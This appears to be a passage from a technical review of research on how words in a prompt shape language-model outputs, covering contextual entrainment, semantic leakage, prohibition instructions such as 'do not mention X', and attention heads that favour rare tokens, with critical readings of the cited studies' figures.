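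They also replaced a head's value at one position with another token's value while holding its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted toward the replacement token and away from the original, more than in control heads. This shows that the head's output carries the identity of the token it attends to, which copying requires. Some heads copied several words of an irrelevant sentence at once, roughly in proportion to the attention each word received.

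### False statements

Niu and colleagues also compared the effects of true and false statements about a different subject from the question. For example, one prompt said that Japan is in Africa and then asked about Greece. This increased the likelihood of "Africa" more than the true statement about Japan increased the likelihood of "Asia". The researchers conclude that entrainment happens regardless of meaning but that meaning affects its size, and they see a possible danger from misinformation.

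The cause may be surprisal rather than falsity. "Africa" is more surprising than "Asia" after "Japan is in", so the key word in the false contexts also had higher surprisal. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Rarity is a less likely explanation, because both words are common.

Kukreja and colleagues instead tested Cerebras-GPT with false statements about the subject of the question itself. The prompt "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is" repeats an entire sequence, which makes it nearly ideal for an induction head. It also contradicts what the model may have learned about Germany. The rise of 9.69 logits in their smallest model therefore combines at least two effects, so it does not measure how much stronger entrainment becomes when a statement is false.

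### Larger models

Kukreja and colleagues found that random words in the prompt had a larger effect in larger models, in both Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. In Pythia, a random word's logit rose by 1.68 in the 410-million-parameter model and by 2.78 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Irrelevant sentences also had a larger effect in larger models, but related true sentences had a smaller one. With related true sentences, the distracting token gained 7.06 logits in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 3.90 in the largest.

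But the correct answer's logit without any context also grew with model size. After a random word, the correct answer's logit was 5.54 higher than that word's in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 higher in the largest. These gaps correspond to probability ratios of about 250 and 3,800. The largest model's output shifted more toward the random word than the smallest model's did, but the largest model was still much less likely to produce it.

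Related contexts did change which answer scored higher. With a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" before a question about Germany, the smallest model scored the distracting token above the correct one by 4.09 logits on average, while the largest scored the correct one higher by 4.37. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at reproducing patterns and at filtering out content that conflicts with stored knowledge, and that a random word isn't filtered out because it doesn't conflict with that knowledge. They did not examine the models' internal workings to check this.

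### Finding the heads and switching them off

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B by giving each of the model's 1,024 heads a switch, and training the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. Each switch has an adjustable probability of turning its head off. The training lowers a loss that, in simplified notation, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{distractor}}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} p_i$$

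where $\ell$ stands for a logit, $H$ is the number of heads, $p_i$ is the probability of turning off head $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of turning heads off. The first term rewards a large lead for the correct answer. The second makes each switched-off head count against the result, so the search looks for a small set. A switch that jumps between on and off has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses a smooth approximation to adjust the probabilities and real on/off settings to run the model.

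For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. On test questions that the search had not used, adding the context raised the average rank of the distracting token, a wrong capital, from 1,757 to 38 among all possible next tokens. With the 36 heads turned off, its average rank with the same context was 1,290. The correct capital's average rank was 1.00 in every condition.

In one example, the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow came before a question about Nigeria. "Berlin" rose to second and "Moscow" to fourth. With the heads turned off, the two words fell to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" does not occur in that prompt, so its rise must come from its association with "Germany" rather than from entrainment in the strict sense.

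Switching off the heads only slightly reduced accuracy on other tasks. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three tokens. By that measure, accuracy with two worked examples fell from 94.6% to 91.6% on spelling correction and from 94.0% to 93.0% on translation. On ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.5%.

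Still, turning these heads off may do more than reverse the effect of context. The loss falls with any increase in the correct answer's lead, even beyond its level without context. That lead was 10.76 logits without context and 13.20 with the distracting context and the heads off.

### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues found different numbers of heads for different relations, from 30 for national languages to 110 for products and their makers, and they conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task. Their own reruns make this conclusion less certain. Five new searches for the capital-city relation selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two of these sets shared 32% to 55% of the heads that appeared in either, compared with about 3% to 5% for random selection. This overlap is well above chance, but the sets still vary from run to run, so some of the difference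 between relations may be due to the search itself.

Switching off the capital-city heads also helped with other kinds of question. On questions about largest cities, it raised the correct answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as switching off the heads selected for those questions. On questions about company headquarters, it raised the lead only from 3.94 to 6.81, while switching off the heads selected for those questions raised it to 14.68.

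Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined how much the attention heads selected for different relations overlap in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 19 relations, from animal categories to the tools used for a task, and selected a set of 80 heads for each relation and one set of 80 for a mixture of them all. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appeared in at least one of the single-relation sets. Switching off the mixed set restored 1.46 times the lead that the distracting context had removed, compared with 1.40 times for the set selected for the relation being tested. Switching off heads rarely selected for individual relations restored only 0.08 times the lead.

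Different relations share a group of heads, with some variation. A set selected on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones, and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi found the same pattern in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They included only cases where the distracting fact had lowered the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. This is reasonable for studying harm, but it leaves out cases where context did nothing or helped.

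It is less clear that the shared heads are specifically entrainment heads. In a typical prompt, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the word "is" appears before "Tokyo" and again at the end, so an induction head could copy "Tokyo". Some of the shared heads may therefore be induction heads, and repeating the search with random words would help to find out.

### From words to sentences

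Liu and Chu extend the idea to whole sentences. Their prompt might contain "Paris is part of France." and then ask which country Tokyo is in. They measure how likely the model is to reply with the sentence about Paris, compared with its likelihood when the prompt contains only the question. For a context sentence $c$ and a question $q$, sentence-level entrainment is

$$\mathcal{E}(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\left[\log p(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log p(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

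where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $c_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. They tested 26 models from seven families, using LRE facts and statements of opinion based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The average rise of 2.02 per token in the six models they studied most closely makes each token about 7.5 times as likely.

Liu and Chu reason that if every token that has appeared becomes more likely, a sentence made of such tokens must become more likely too. But their measure of sentence-level entrainment partly measures induction. Once the reply contains "Paris is part", it has begun to repeat a sequence from the prompt, and an induction head can supply "of". Only the first token tests entrainment without any repetition, and the average does not show it separately.

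It also varies differently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the rise for opinion statements shrank from 3.91 per token at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. On LRE, the rise shrank with size for true statements but grew slightly for false ones about the subject of the question. Kukreja and colleagues had found a fourfold drop for false statements of that kind. They measured one token in older models, while Liu and Chu averaged over sentences in newer ones, so both results can be right. Neither is a good basis for claiming that larger models generally copy falsehoods less.

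The models' answers changed a great deal when they could write freely. On LRE questions, the six models' average accuracy was 74.1% without context, 55.9% after a true statement about something else and 46.5% after a false one. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% without context to 44.7% after a true statement and 22.4% after a false one. Its instruction-tuned version fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% and 55.3%. Evidently, a change that rarely affects the top token when the prompt closely constrains the answer can accompany much larger changes in open-ended replies.

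Copying cannot explain all of this. Liu and Chu also put a model's own earlier reply in front of the question. If the model had simply copied that reply, its accuracy would have stayed the same, but the accuracy of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 80.8% to 53.2%.

### Why the correct answer loses probability

Niu and colleagues' figures show a similar discrepancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word lowered the probability of the correct answer by about five percentage points but gained only about 0.3 points itself, so more than nine tenths of the lost probability went to other tokens. The correct answer's logit fell by 1.17, which a higher logit for another token would not cause.

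In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues look for the cause of such losses in five models. Putting "Computers are useful" before a question about the capital of Germany lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. To find the attention heads involved, they score each head by how much it attends to the irrelevant sentence and how much that sentence reduces the head's contribution to the correct answer. They call the highest-scoring ones intrusion heads.

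When the irrelevant sentence is present, part of these heads' attention moves to it, and their output then favours words from that sentence and words associated with them. Because a head's attention weights must add up to one, more attention to this sentence leaves less for the rest of the prompt. The heads' support for "Berlin" falls mainly because they pass on less from the question, not because the words about computers push "Berlin" down.

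Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from attending to the context. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text on four other tasks, and kept most of the benefit of useful context. Blocking the heads gives stronger evidence than the scores alone, because the scores measure a head's direct contribution to a logit, not the effect of removing it.

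Blocking attention to irrelevant text does not always work, because the text can influence the answer indirectly. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the irrelevant text in a whole group of middle-layer heads, the correct answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. Giving those heads the outputs they would have had without that text recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit. The irrelevant words may already have altered other vectors that the heads use. But this replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the gain from a context that stated the answer, so it would be a poor general remedy.

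Liu and Chu's attempt to switch off entrainment supports the same conclusion. They switched off attention heads selected separately for each relation, and sentence-level entrainment fell from 2.02 to 0.05 per token. Accuracy was still lower with context (62.1%) than without it (70.7%), a gap of 8.6 points, or about half the original 16.8. Making a copied sentence less likely helps, but a distracting sentence also harms the answer in other ways.

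### Does entrainment favour rare words?

Entrainment affects common words such as "Asia" and "yellow", so a word does not have to be rare for it to occur. A rare word's probability can increase many times over and still be far lower than the correct answer's.

Rare words may still get a larger logit increase than common ones. Niu and colleagues' appendices divide the results by relation and by model, but not by how common the distracting token is. Liu and Chu average over all the tokens in a sentence, which mixes rare tokens with common ones. Zheng and Shi required every answer to be a single token, which excludes many rarer words.

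Niu and colleagues' figures for 16 individual relations allow a rough check of whether less expected tokens gain more. In related contexts, the distracting token tended to gain less when its logit was already high (r = −0.75, calculated from their averages for Llama-3.1-8B). Two relations about fruit colours account for much of this correlation. Their distracting tokens started at 11.47 and 13.35 and gained only 0.58 and 1.23. But the comparison between types of context does not support a general rule, because random words started almost six logits lower than related distractors and gained slightly less.

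Existing data should allow a direct test. Kukreja and colleagues' study of model size used more than 1.1 million prompts with random words, and it included the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Researchers could count how often each word occurs in that training data and compare the rise in log-odds for rare and common words. A larger rise for rare words would suggest that models have learned the burstiness of real text, while an equal rise would suggest a cruder rule.

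## How distinctive words colour unrelated text

Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o answers "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, in which a word that should be irrelevant influences the output through its associations. In contextual entrainment, by contrast, the word itself reappears in the output.

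In another of their examples, a man likes ants, and the model gives his favourite food as ant-covered chocolate. The literal meaning of a word in an idiom can also affect the output. In one prompt, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and a day later she stays at home because she has hurt herself. The model names her "ankle" as the injured part, which fits the literal meaning of "feet".

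### The leak rate

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts around colours, animals, foods, occupations, idioms and similar concepts. Each has a control prompt, usually the same text without the concept. For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the control is "His favorite food is". Suppose a model completes the control with "pizza" and the full prompt with "eucalyptus leaves". A separate program then scores how close each answer is in meaning to "koalas". If $s$ is that similarity score, $k$ the concept, $a$ the answer to the full prompt and $b$ the answer to the control, the pair scores

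$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(k,a) > s(k,b) \\ 0 & \text{if } s(k,a) < s(k,b) \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equal} \end{cases}$$

The leak rate is the average of these scores, as a percentage. If the concept has no effect, the two answers are equally likely to be the closer one, so the chance level is 50%.

The leak rate measures how often answers move toward the concept, but not how far. A rate of 77% could mean that 54% of the pairs always leak and the rest split evenly, or that every pair leans slightly toward the concept. The 50% baseline assumes that nothing else about the longer prompt moves the answer closer to the concept. Comparing "He likes yellow" with "He likes purple" would be a stricter test.

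The study used three measures of similarity. BERTScore compares two texts word by word, while SentenceBERT and OpenAI's embeddings turn each text into a single vector and compare the vectors. As a check, two English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study saw a concept and two answers, and chose the answer more closely related to the concept, or neither. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, their choices gave a leak rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% by the automatic measures. The automatic scores may be somewhat too high, but the two speakers also found the effect. They judged only whether the answer was related to the concept, not whether the connection was out of place.

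### Thirteen models, four temperatures, three languages

All 13 models scored above 50% by all three measures. By BERTScore, GPT-3.5 had a leak rate of 74.3%, GPT-4 70.8% and GPT-4o 76.9%. The other ten were Llama models, in pairs with and without further training to follow instructions or hold conversations:

| Llama model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
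| Llama-2, 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama-2, 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3, 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The tuned version leaked more in every pair, though the difference for the 13-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this kind of training rewards specific answers over generic ones, but they did not test this.

The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. This suggests that leaks in these models often come from their most probable tokens, and that randomness tends to reduce leaking. The GPT models showed no clear trend.

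With the help of native speakers, the researchers translated the prompts into Hebrew and Chinese. They also made mixed prompts, with the concept in Hebrew or Chinese and the rest in English. Human judgements of GPT-4o's answers gave leak rates between 70.6% and 78.4% across these four settings. The answers to the mixed prompts were mainly in English, so the model could not have produced them by copying the foreign word and must have used its meaning.

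Leakage also occurred in longer outputs. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o wrote about a coastal town, seashells and dolphins. It suggested blueberry pancakes when asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan.

### Do larger models leak more?

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected small models to leak less, because they might not have learned the associations. She tested four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family on the original 109 prompts and on 720 new prompts about colours. Each cell gives the leak rate by BERTScore and then by SentenceBERT:

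| Parameters | Original prompts | Colour prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3% / 77.5% | 60.7% / 61.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2% / 79.4% | 71.8% / 69.6% |
| 3 billion | 83.0% / 73.9% | 77.4% / 80.3% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% / 80.6% | 73.4% / 66.4% |

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) overstates this study's results in citing it as finding that larger models leak more. The 3-billion-parameter model had the highest rate in three of the four columns, but Smilga attributes this mostly to its tendency to repeat the prompt's own words. Given a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, for example, it made the candles "tangerine orange" too. The largest model was also compressed to fit on the available hardware, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The results do support a consistent rise from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

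A low leak rate in a small model isn't necessarily a good sign, because the model may be making little use of the prompt's first sentence. The smallest model continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote about a ghostly figure after "charcoal black" and a squirrel on the roof after "chestnut brown".

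The colour prompts covered three types of association. Leakage was strongest when the prompt mentioned a colour and the model had to name something else, such as a job, and made a man who likes red a firefighter (74.3% by BERTScore, averaged over the four models). It was weaker when the model had to name a second colour (67.4%), and weakest when the colour was part of a name or a set phrase such as "rose-colored glasses" (64.0%). The last two types were about equal by SentenceBERT. Smilga had expected more leakage when the model had to name a second colour, since it could simply repeat the first, but only the 3-billion-parameter model showed this pattern.

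### Hiding a word in a story

Holtzman and West tested whether a model can keep any trace of a word out of its writing. They put a secret word, such as "violin", in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message), told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then gave the same model two stories written with different secrets and asked it to pick the one whose secret was "violin". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another version, they told the model to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret when writing the story.

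| Model | Told not to mention or hint | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

No story contained the secret word, but when the word was "violin", Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. Without the instruction to keep the word secret, four of the five models in the main analysis scored between 97% and 100%, so the instruction reduced leakage for those four. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction.

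The scores far below 50% in the last column also show that the stories reveal the secret. When Opus was told to avoid everything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. That story seems less connected with patience than almost any other, so the guesser gets it wrong. Reversing the guesses for GPT-5.4 would make them right 91% of the time. Sonnet's avoidance showed in its choice of setting. It set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse when told to avoid its secret, but wrote about a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse".

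These percentages are less precise than they look. Each model wrote one story per secret, so its 420 trials reuse the same 15 stories in different pairs and orders, but the significance tests treat the trials as independent. A few unusual stories could easily produce scores such as 42% and 45%, but are much less likely to account for scores such as 79% and 9%.

The score also depends on which model does the guessing. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. This matters for the claim about size, because Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a score of 84% at 70 billion. By default the same model wrote the stories and guessed, so the small models may have leaked their secrets but failed to detect the leaks.

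Leakage also required a task that gave the model enough choice in what to write. When the models wrote short jokes, scores stayed between 46% and 55%, and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.

### Naming a thing in order to exclude it

An instruction not to mention something usually has to name it, and the name itself affects the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "violin" in a prompt adds 2 to its own logit and 1 to the logits of "strings" and "bow", and that "do not mention" subtracts 5 from "violin" alone. Compared with having no instruction, "violin" ends up 3 lower, but "strings" and "bow" end up 1 higher. A story written under this instruction would avoid the word but still reveal the violin through related words. An instruction to avoid all associations would lower "strings" and "bow" too, perhaps so far that the absence of music becomes noticeable.

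Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found a small effect of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model for descriptions, for example of an arctic environment, and added "Do not mention white bear" to some prompts. The forbidden terms disappeared from the output, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it (a similarity difference of 0.012, with an effect size of 0.23, which is conventionally small). Asking the model to include the concept had a much larger effect, so the prohibition worked, but not completely.

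Telling a model not to use a word can make that word more likely, though it usually doesn't. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an expected one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The instruction raised the word's probability in about 16% of the prompts. The share was 27% among the 624 prompts where the model's top answer still contained the word, and 13% among the others.

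The largest increases came where the forbidden word had been an unlikely answer. Among 1,004 prompts where it started below 20%, the model's top answer contained it in only 62, and in those 62 the instruction had raised its probability by an average of 41 percentage points. Part of that increase is a selection effect, as Rana acknowledges, because a word can become the top answer only if its probability ends up high. Where the word started at 80% or more and the model still used it, the instruction had typically lowered its probability, but by only 19 points, compared with 90 points where the model complied. The model's attention to the forbidden word was nearly the same whether or not it complied. These results come from one model and one-word answers.

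Weak suppression can also cause failures when the prompt never names the answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models repeat their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question is negated, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. That question doesn't contain "Madrid", so the word's presence in the prompt can't be the cause.

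Models do process the word "not", however. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention in the middle layers promotes content that fits the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A similar process might explain why a model told to avoid patience writes about rage, but Holtzman and West did not look inside their models.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction "do not mention X" makes X more likely in most of nine open models. Its main measure compares the probability of X soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of filler. Any word would probably be more likely soon after it was mentioned, so this comparison does not show that the prohibition itself makes X more likely.

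### Rarity, association and empty prompts

A word does not have to be rare to leak, since "yellow", "red" and "doctor" are all common words that do. It is unclear whether rare words leak more, because none of these studies varies word frequency while holding meaning constant. Smilga included less common shades such as "cobalt blue" but did not report them separately, and "cobalt blue" also contains the common word "blue".

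The closest thing to a test is a repeat of the story experiment with new words. Holtzman and West had chosen the original 15 secrets themselves, including "cactus", "telescope" and "entropy". For the repeat, they drew 15 nouns at random from ranks 1,000 to 5,000 of a frequency list for American English, including "judge", "ice" and "absence". The average score of the four models that had clearly leaked their secrets fell from 76% to 65%. They attribute the drop to the new words being less distinctive. But "cactus" is probably rarer than "ice" and also suggests a much narrower range of settings, so the comparison doesn't show whether frequency or association caused the drop. Some individual results fit association better as the explanation. GPT-5.4 picked the right story for "justice" in 86% of trials and for "bracket" in none, although "justice" is surely the more common word.

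The lack of other content probably matters too. "He likes yellow" is the only information about the man in the prompt, so the model has little else to base his job on. Holtzman and West added a competing subject by telling the writer to focus on a second word instead of the secret. With Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while detection of the second word reached 71%. The shift was partial in DeepSeek and Opus and did not occur in Sonnet.

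They also point out that a guesser that had to name the secret outright never found both words in the same trial, and they take this as a sign that a model writes toward one concept at a time. But the guesser found the real secret in only 12 of 75 trials and the second word in 9, so if the two were independent, there would still be no overlap about one time in five.

### Leakage or ordinary coherence?

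A writer who mentions that a man likes yellow may well intend that detail to matter. Smilga raises this possibility and notes that leakage can make text more varied and more responsive to its context. Church's newspaper counts also support this possibility, since words related to the first half of an article were more likely to appear in the second.

Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a connection stronger than natural text would contain. But their leak rate compares models with a 50% chance level, not with how people would complete the same sentences. Without human completions, we cannot tell how much of GPT-4o's 77% leak rate is excessive. The idiom results are harder to explain as coherence, because stage fright does not make an ankle injury more likely.

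In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested one form of the coherence argument, which holds that the model is building a consistent picture of a single person. They wrote prompts that linked the concept to one person and then left a sentence about another person to complete, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still had leak rates above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

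They then looked at gender stereotypes. In four models without instruction tuning, the odds of the stereotyped pronoun were on average 2.2 times as high after a sentence with a stereotyped concept, such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", as after a neutral sentence. When the concept was mentioned only incidentally, for example when the person walked past the store, the odds were still 1.9 times as high. Across all nine models, incidental mentions of concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

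Leakage can therefore occur even when the model's sentences are about different people. But such a text can still be coherent as a whole, and passages that mention cosmetics stores may well contain more women than other passages. So some shift toward women could be accurate when predicting how a text continues, but it is a poor basis for guessing the gender of someone who walked past a shop.

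## Whether attention favours rare tokens

Researchers have found individual attention heads that give rare tokens more weight. If heads generally did this, it would be a simple explanation of rare tokens' influence on the output. But researchers have also found heads that put most of their weight on commas, and a model in which rare words get hardly any extra weight but contribute more per unit of weight.

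### How one token can take over a head

Softmax turns small leads in score into large leads in weight. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens and a head gives all but one of them the same score. If the remaining token's score is higher by $m$ (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$), its attention weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + n - 1}$$

In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an even split would give each token 0.1% of the attention. If one token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets about 13%, because its relative weight is $e^5$, or about 148, while the other 999 tokens have a weight of 1 each. If its score is 8 higher, it gets about 75%.

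Solving for the lead gives

$$m = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A token therefore keeps the same weight in a longer prompt only if its lead in attention score grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

| Tokens in the prompt | Lead needed for half the weight | Weight with a lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 23% |
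| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3% |

Trained heads can produce leads of this size. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calculated scores from the weights of GPT-2's first layer. In one head, the part of the score that depends on the pair of tokens ranged from −47 to 127, or from about −6 to 16 after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$. But the highest scores in that head occur when the earlier token is identical to the current one, so these large leads come from repetition, which can happen with any word.

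The weight a rare token gets also depends on what else is in the prompt. If ten of the 1,000 tokens each have a lead of 5, together they get 60% of the weight, but each gets only 6%. A head that favoured rare tokens would single out a drug name in a letter about holidays, but not in a list of prescriptions. Even if a token gets all the weight in one head, that is only one of the model's many heads.

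### Heads that pick out rare words

In an early example from machine translation, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French. They studied the 48 attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the model's top logit, which they calculated by tracing that logit back through the network. In every model, one head in the first layer was far more important than the others in that layer, and it tended to attend to the rarest words.

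In the model trained on film and television subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, counting only sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most common. In models trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than 50% of sentences that met the same condition.

The rare-word head usually gave its largest weight to the rarest token, but Voita and colleagues note that this maximum weight was low on average. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word, by comparison, gave that word an average weight of more than 0.8. The rare-word head was therefore important even though it did not concentrate its attention on a single token.

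They also removed heads gradually while retraining the encoder. With 17 of the 48 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function they had identified, including attention to rare words. But they describe the heads that track neighbouring words and grammatical relations as the last to be removed.

A head's attention to a rare token does not show how much that token affects the others. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) tests this more directly, by preventing all other tokens from attending to a chosen token and measuring the effect on them. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. Their influence was extreme in the first layer of a translation model and in every layer of a model that predicts the next word. In the lower layers of a model trained to fill in blanks, however, rare tokens were not the most influential.

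The extreme influence disappeared when the researchers trained new translation and next-word models with token dropout, which randomly removes tokens from the input during training. A strong reaction to rare tokens may therefore result partly from how a model was trained, and attention may not always produce it. The experiment measured influence on the vectors of other tokens inside the model, and a large change in those vectors need not produce a large change in the output.

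### Rare words and memorised text

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head that favours rare words. The researchers came across it while studying which parts of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with public training data, allow it to recite text from memory. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data, and it continued 442 of them word for word for another 50 tokens.

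To find the parts of the model involved, they calculated which weights would have to change most to make it forget these paragraphs without changing how it continued others. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. They then examined how this head distributed its attention over the first 50 tokens when the model began its continuation. They ranked the tokens within each paragraph from rarest to most frequent and added up the attention at each rank. The correlation between attention and corpus frequency was −0.97.

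That number describes an average over many paragraphs, so the attention in any one of them may follow frequency much less closely. It also describes only one head. Most other heads in the same layer attended to frequent tokens such as punctuation and words like "of", so the layer as a whole may not have favoured rare tokens.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use the rare words of a paragraph as a signature to look up the rest. This is plausible, because "Washington" and "Subscribe" narrow down which newsletter the model is reciting far better than "the" does. But the explanation applies best to memorised text, and an attention head that helps a model recognise a familiar page may not have much effect on its answer to a new question.

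They also replaced each of the first 50 tokens, one at a time, with a random token. In one paragraph, replacing "email" reduced the number of correctly recited tokens by 45, although the word was about 20 tokens before the point where the recitation began. Two features of the test may exaggerate this effect. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary is probably rare and out of place, so adding it may have had as much effect as removing "email". The count also stops at the first mismatch. In another paragraph, the altered continuation began with "03" instead of "three actions" and then matched the original for several sentences, but it was counted as failing at the first token.

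On average, tokens close to the continuation had more effect than earlier ones. Memorised paragraphs were also harder to disrupt than others, whereas we would expect them to be easier to disrupt if recitation usually depended on one or two rare words.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-Neo 125M is tiny by current standards. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, looked for a more general pattern in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began by measuring how much a word changes a model's answers. They put each of 800 words into 150 questions, such as whether the word is male or female, and compared the model's answer with its average answer over all 800 words. If $y_{ij}$ is the distribution of answers to question $i$ with word $j$, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average distribution for that question, the word's score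 is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} D_{\text{JS}}\left(y_{ij}, \bar{y}_i\right)$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their main results, from Llama-3.2-1B, words with specific meanings or low frequencies generally scored higher. The pattern remained when they compared only words that split into two tokens, so it was not just a result of rare words having more pieces.

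They then tested whether the weights of attention heads favour such words. A head's query and key matrices can be rewritten as a list of paired directions, each pair with a strength. Two tokens get a high attention score if one token's vector lies along a query direction and the other's lies along the matching key direction. A similar list for the value and output matrices determines how much the head copies. Words that scored higher on the first test had larger components along the strongest key and value directions.

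This suggests that informative words are easier both to attend to and to copy. But Cho and colleagues used the absolute size of each component, which makes no difference for copying but matters for attention, because a large component with the wrong sign lowers the attention score. The measure of information also combines rarity with specific meaning. "Newton" scores highly as the name of a famous person, and a common noun with an equally narrow meaning might score just as highly.

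They also compared the vectors of the same word in 128 sentences. Words with low scores changed more from sentence to sentence than words with high scores. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* likewise found that frequent tokens change more than rare ones. A word such as "he" gets most of its content from its context, so rare words may be influential partly because the common words around them can change more.

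Other results count against dedicated heads for rare words. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) examines feed-forward neurons associated with rare tokens in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. If a few heads supplied these neurons with information, switching off one of those heads should affect the neurons more than switching off a random head. There was no clear difference between the two, and both effects were small, with effect sizes between 0.28 and 0.34. Switching off all the heads in a layer reduced the neurons' activity by 45% to 50%, so attention did contribute, but its contribution was spread over many heads.

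*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), whose title states its conclusion, compared rare and common tokens more carefully than most studies. It defined rare tokens as those occurring fewer than 100 times in a large collection of web text, and common tokens as those occurring more than 10,000 times. It matched each rare token with a common one of similar length, the same part of speech and the same position in the sentence, and tested each pair in 20 contexts. It did not match tokens by meaning, so one token in a pair could still be more specific than the other.

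These two studies do not directly contradict the earlier ones. *No Clustering, No Routing* switched off heads in layers 20 to 30, while the rare-word heads in the translation models and GPT-Neo were in early layers. An early head could pick out rare words even if later layers have no special route for them.

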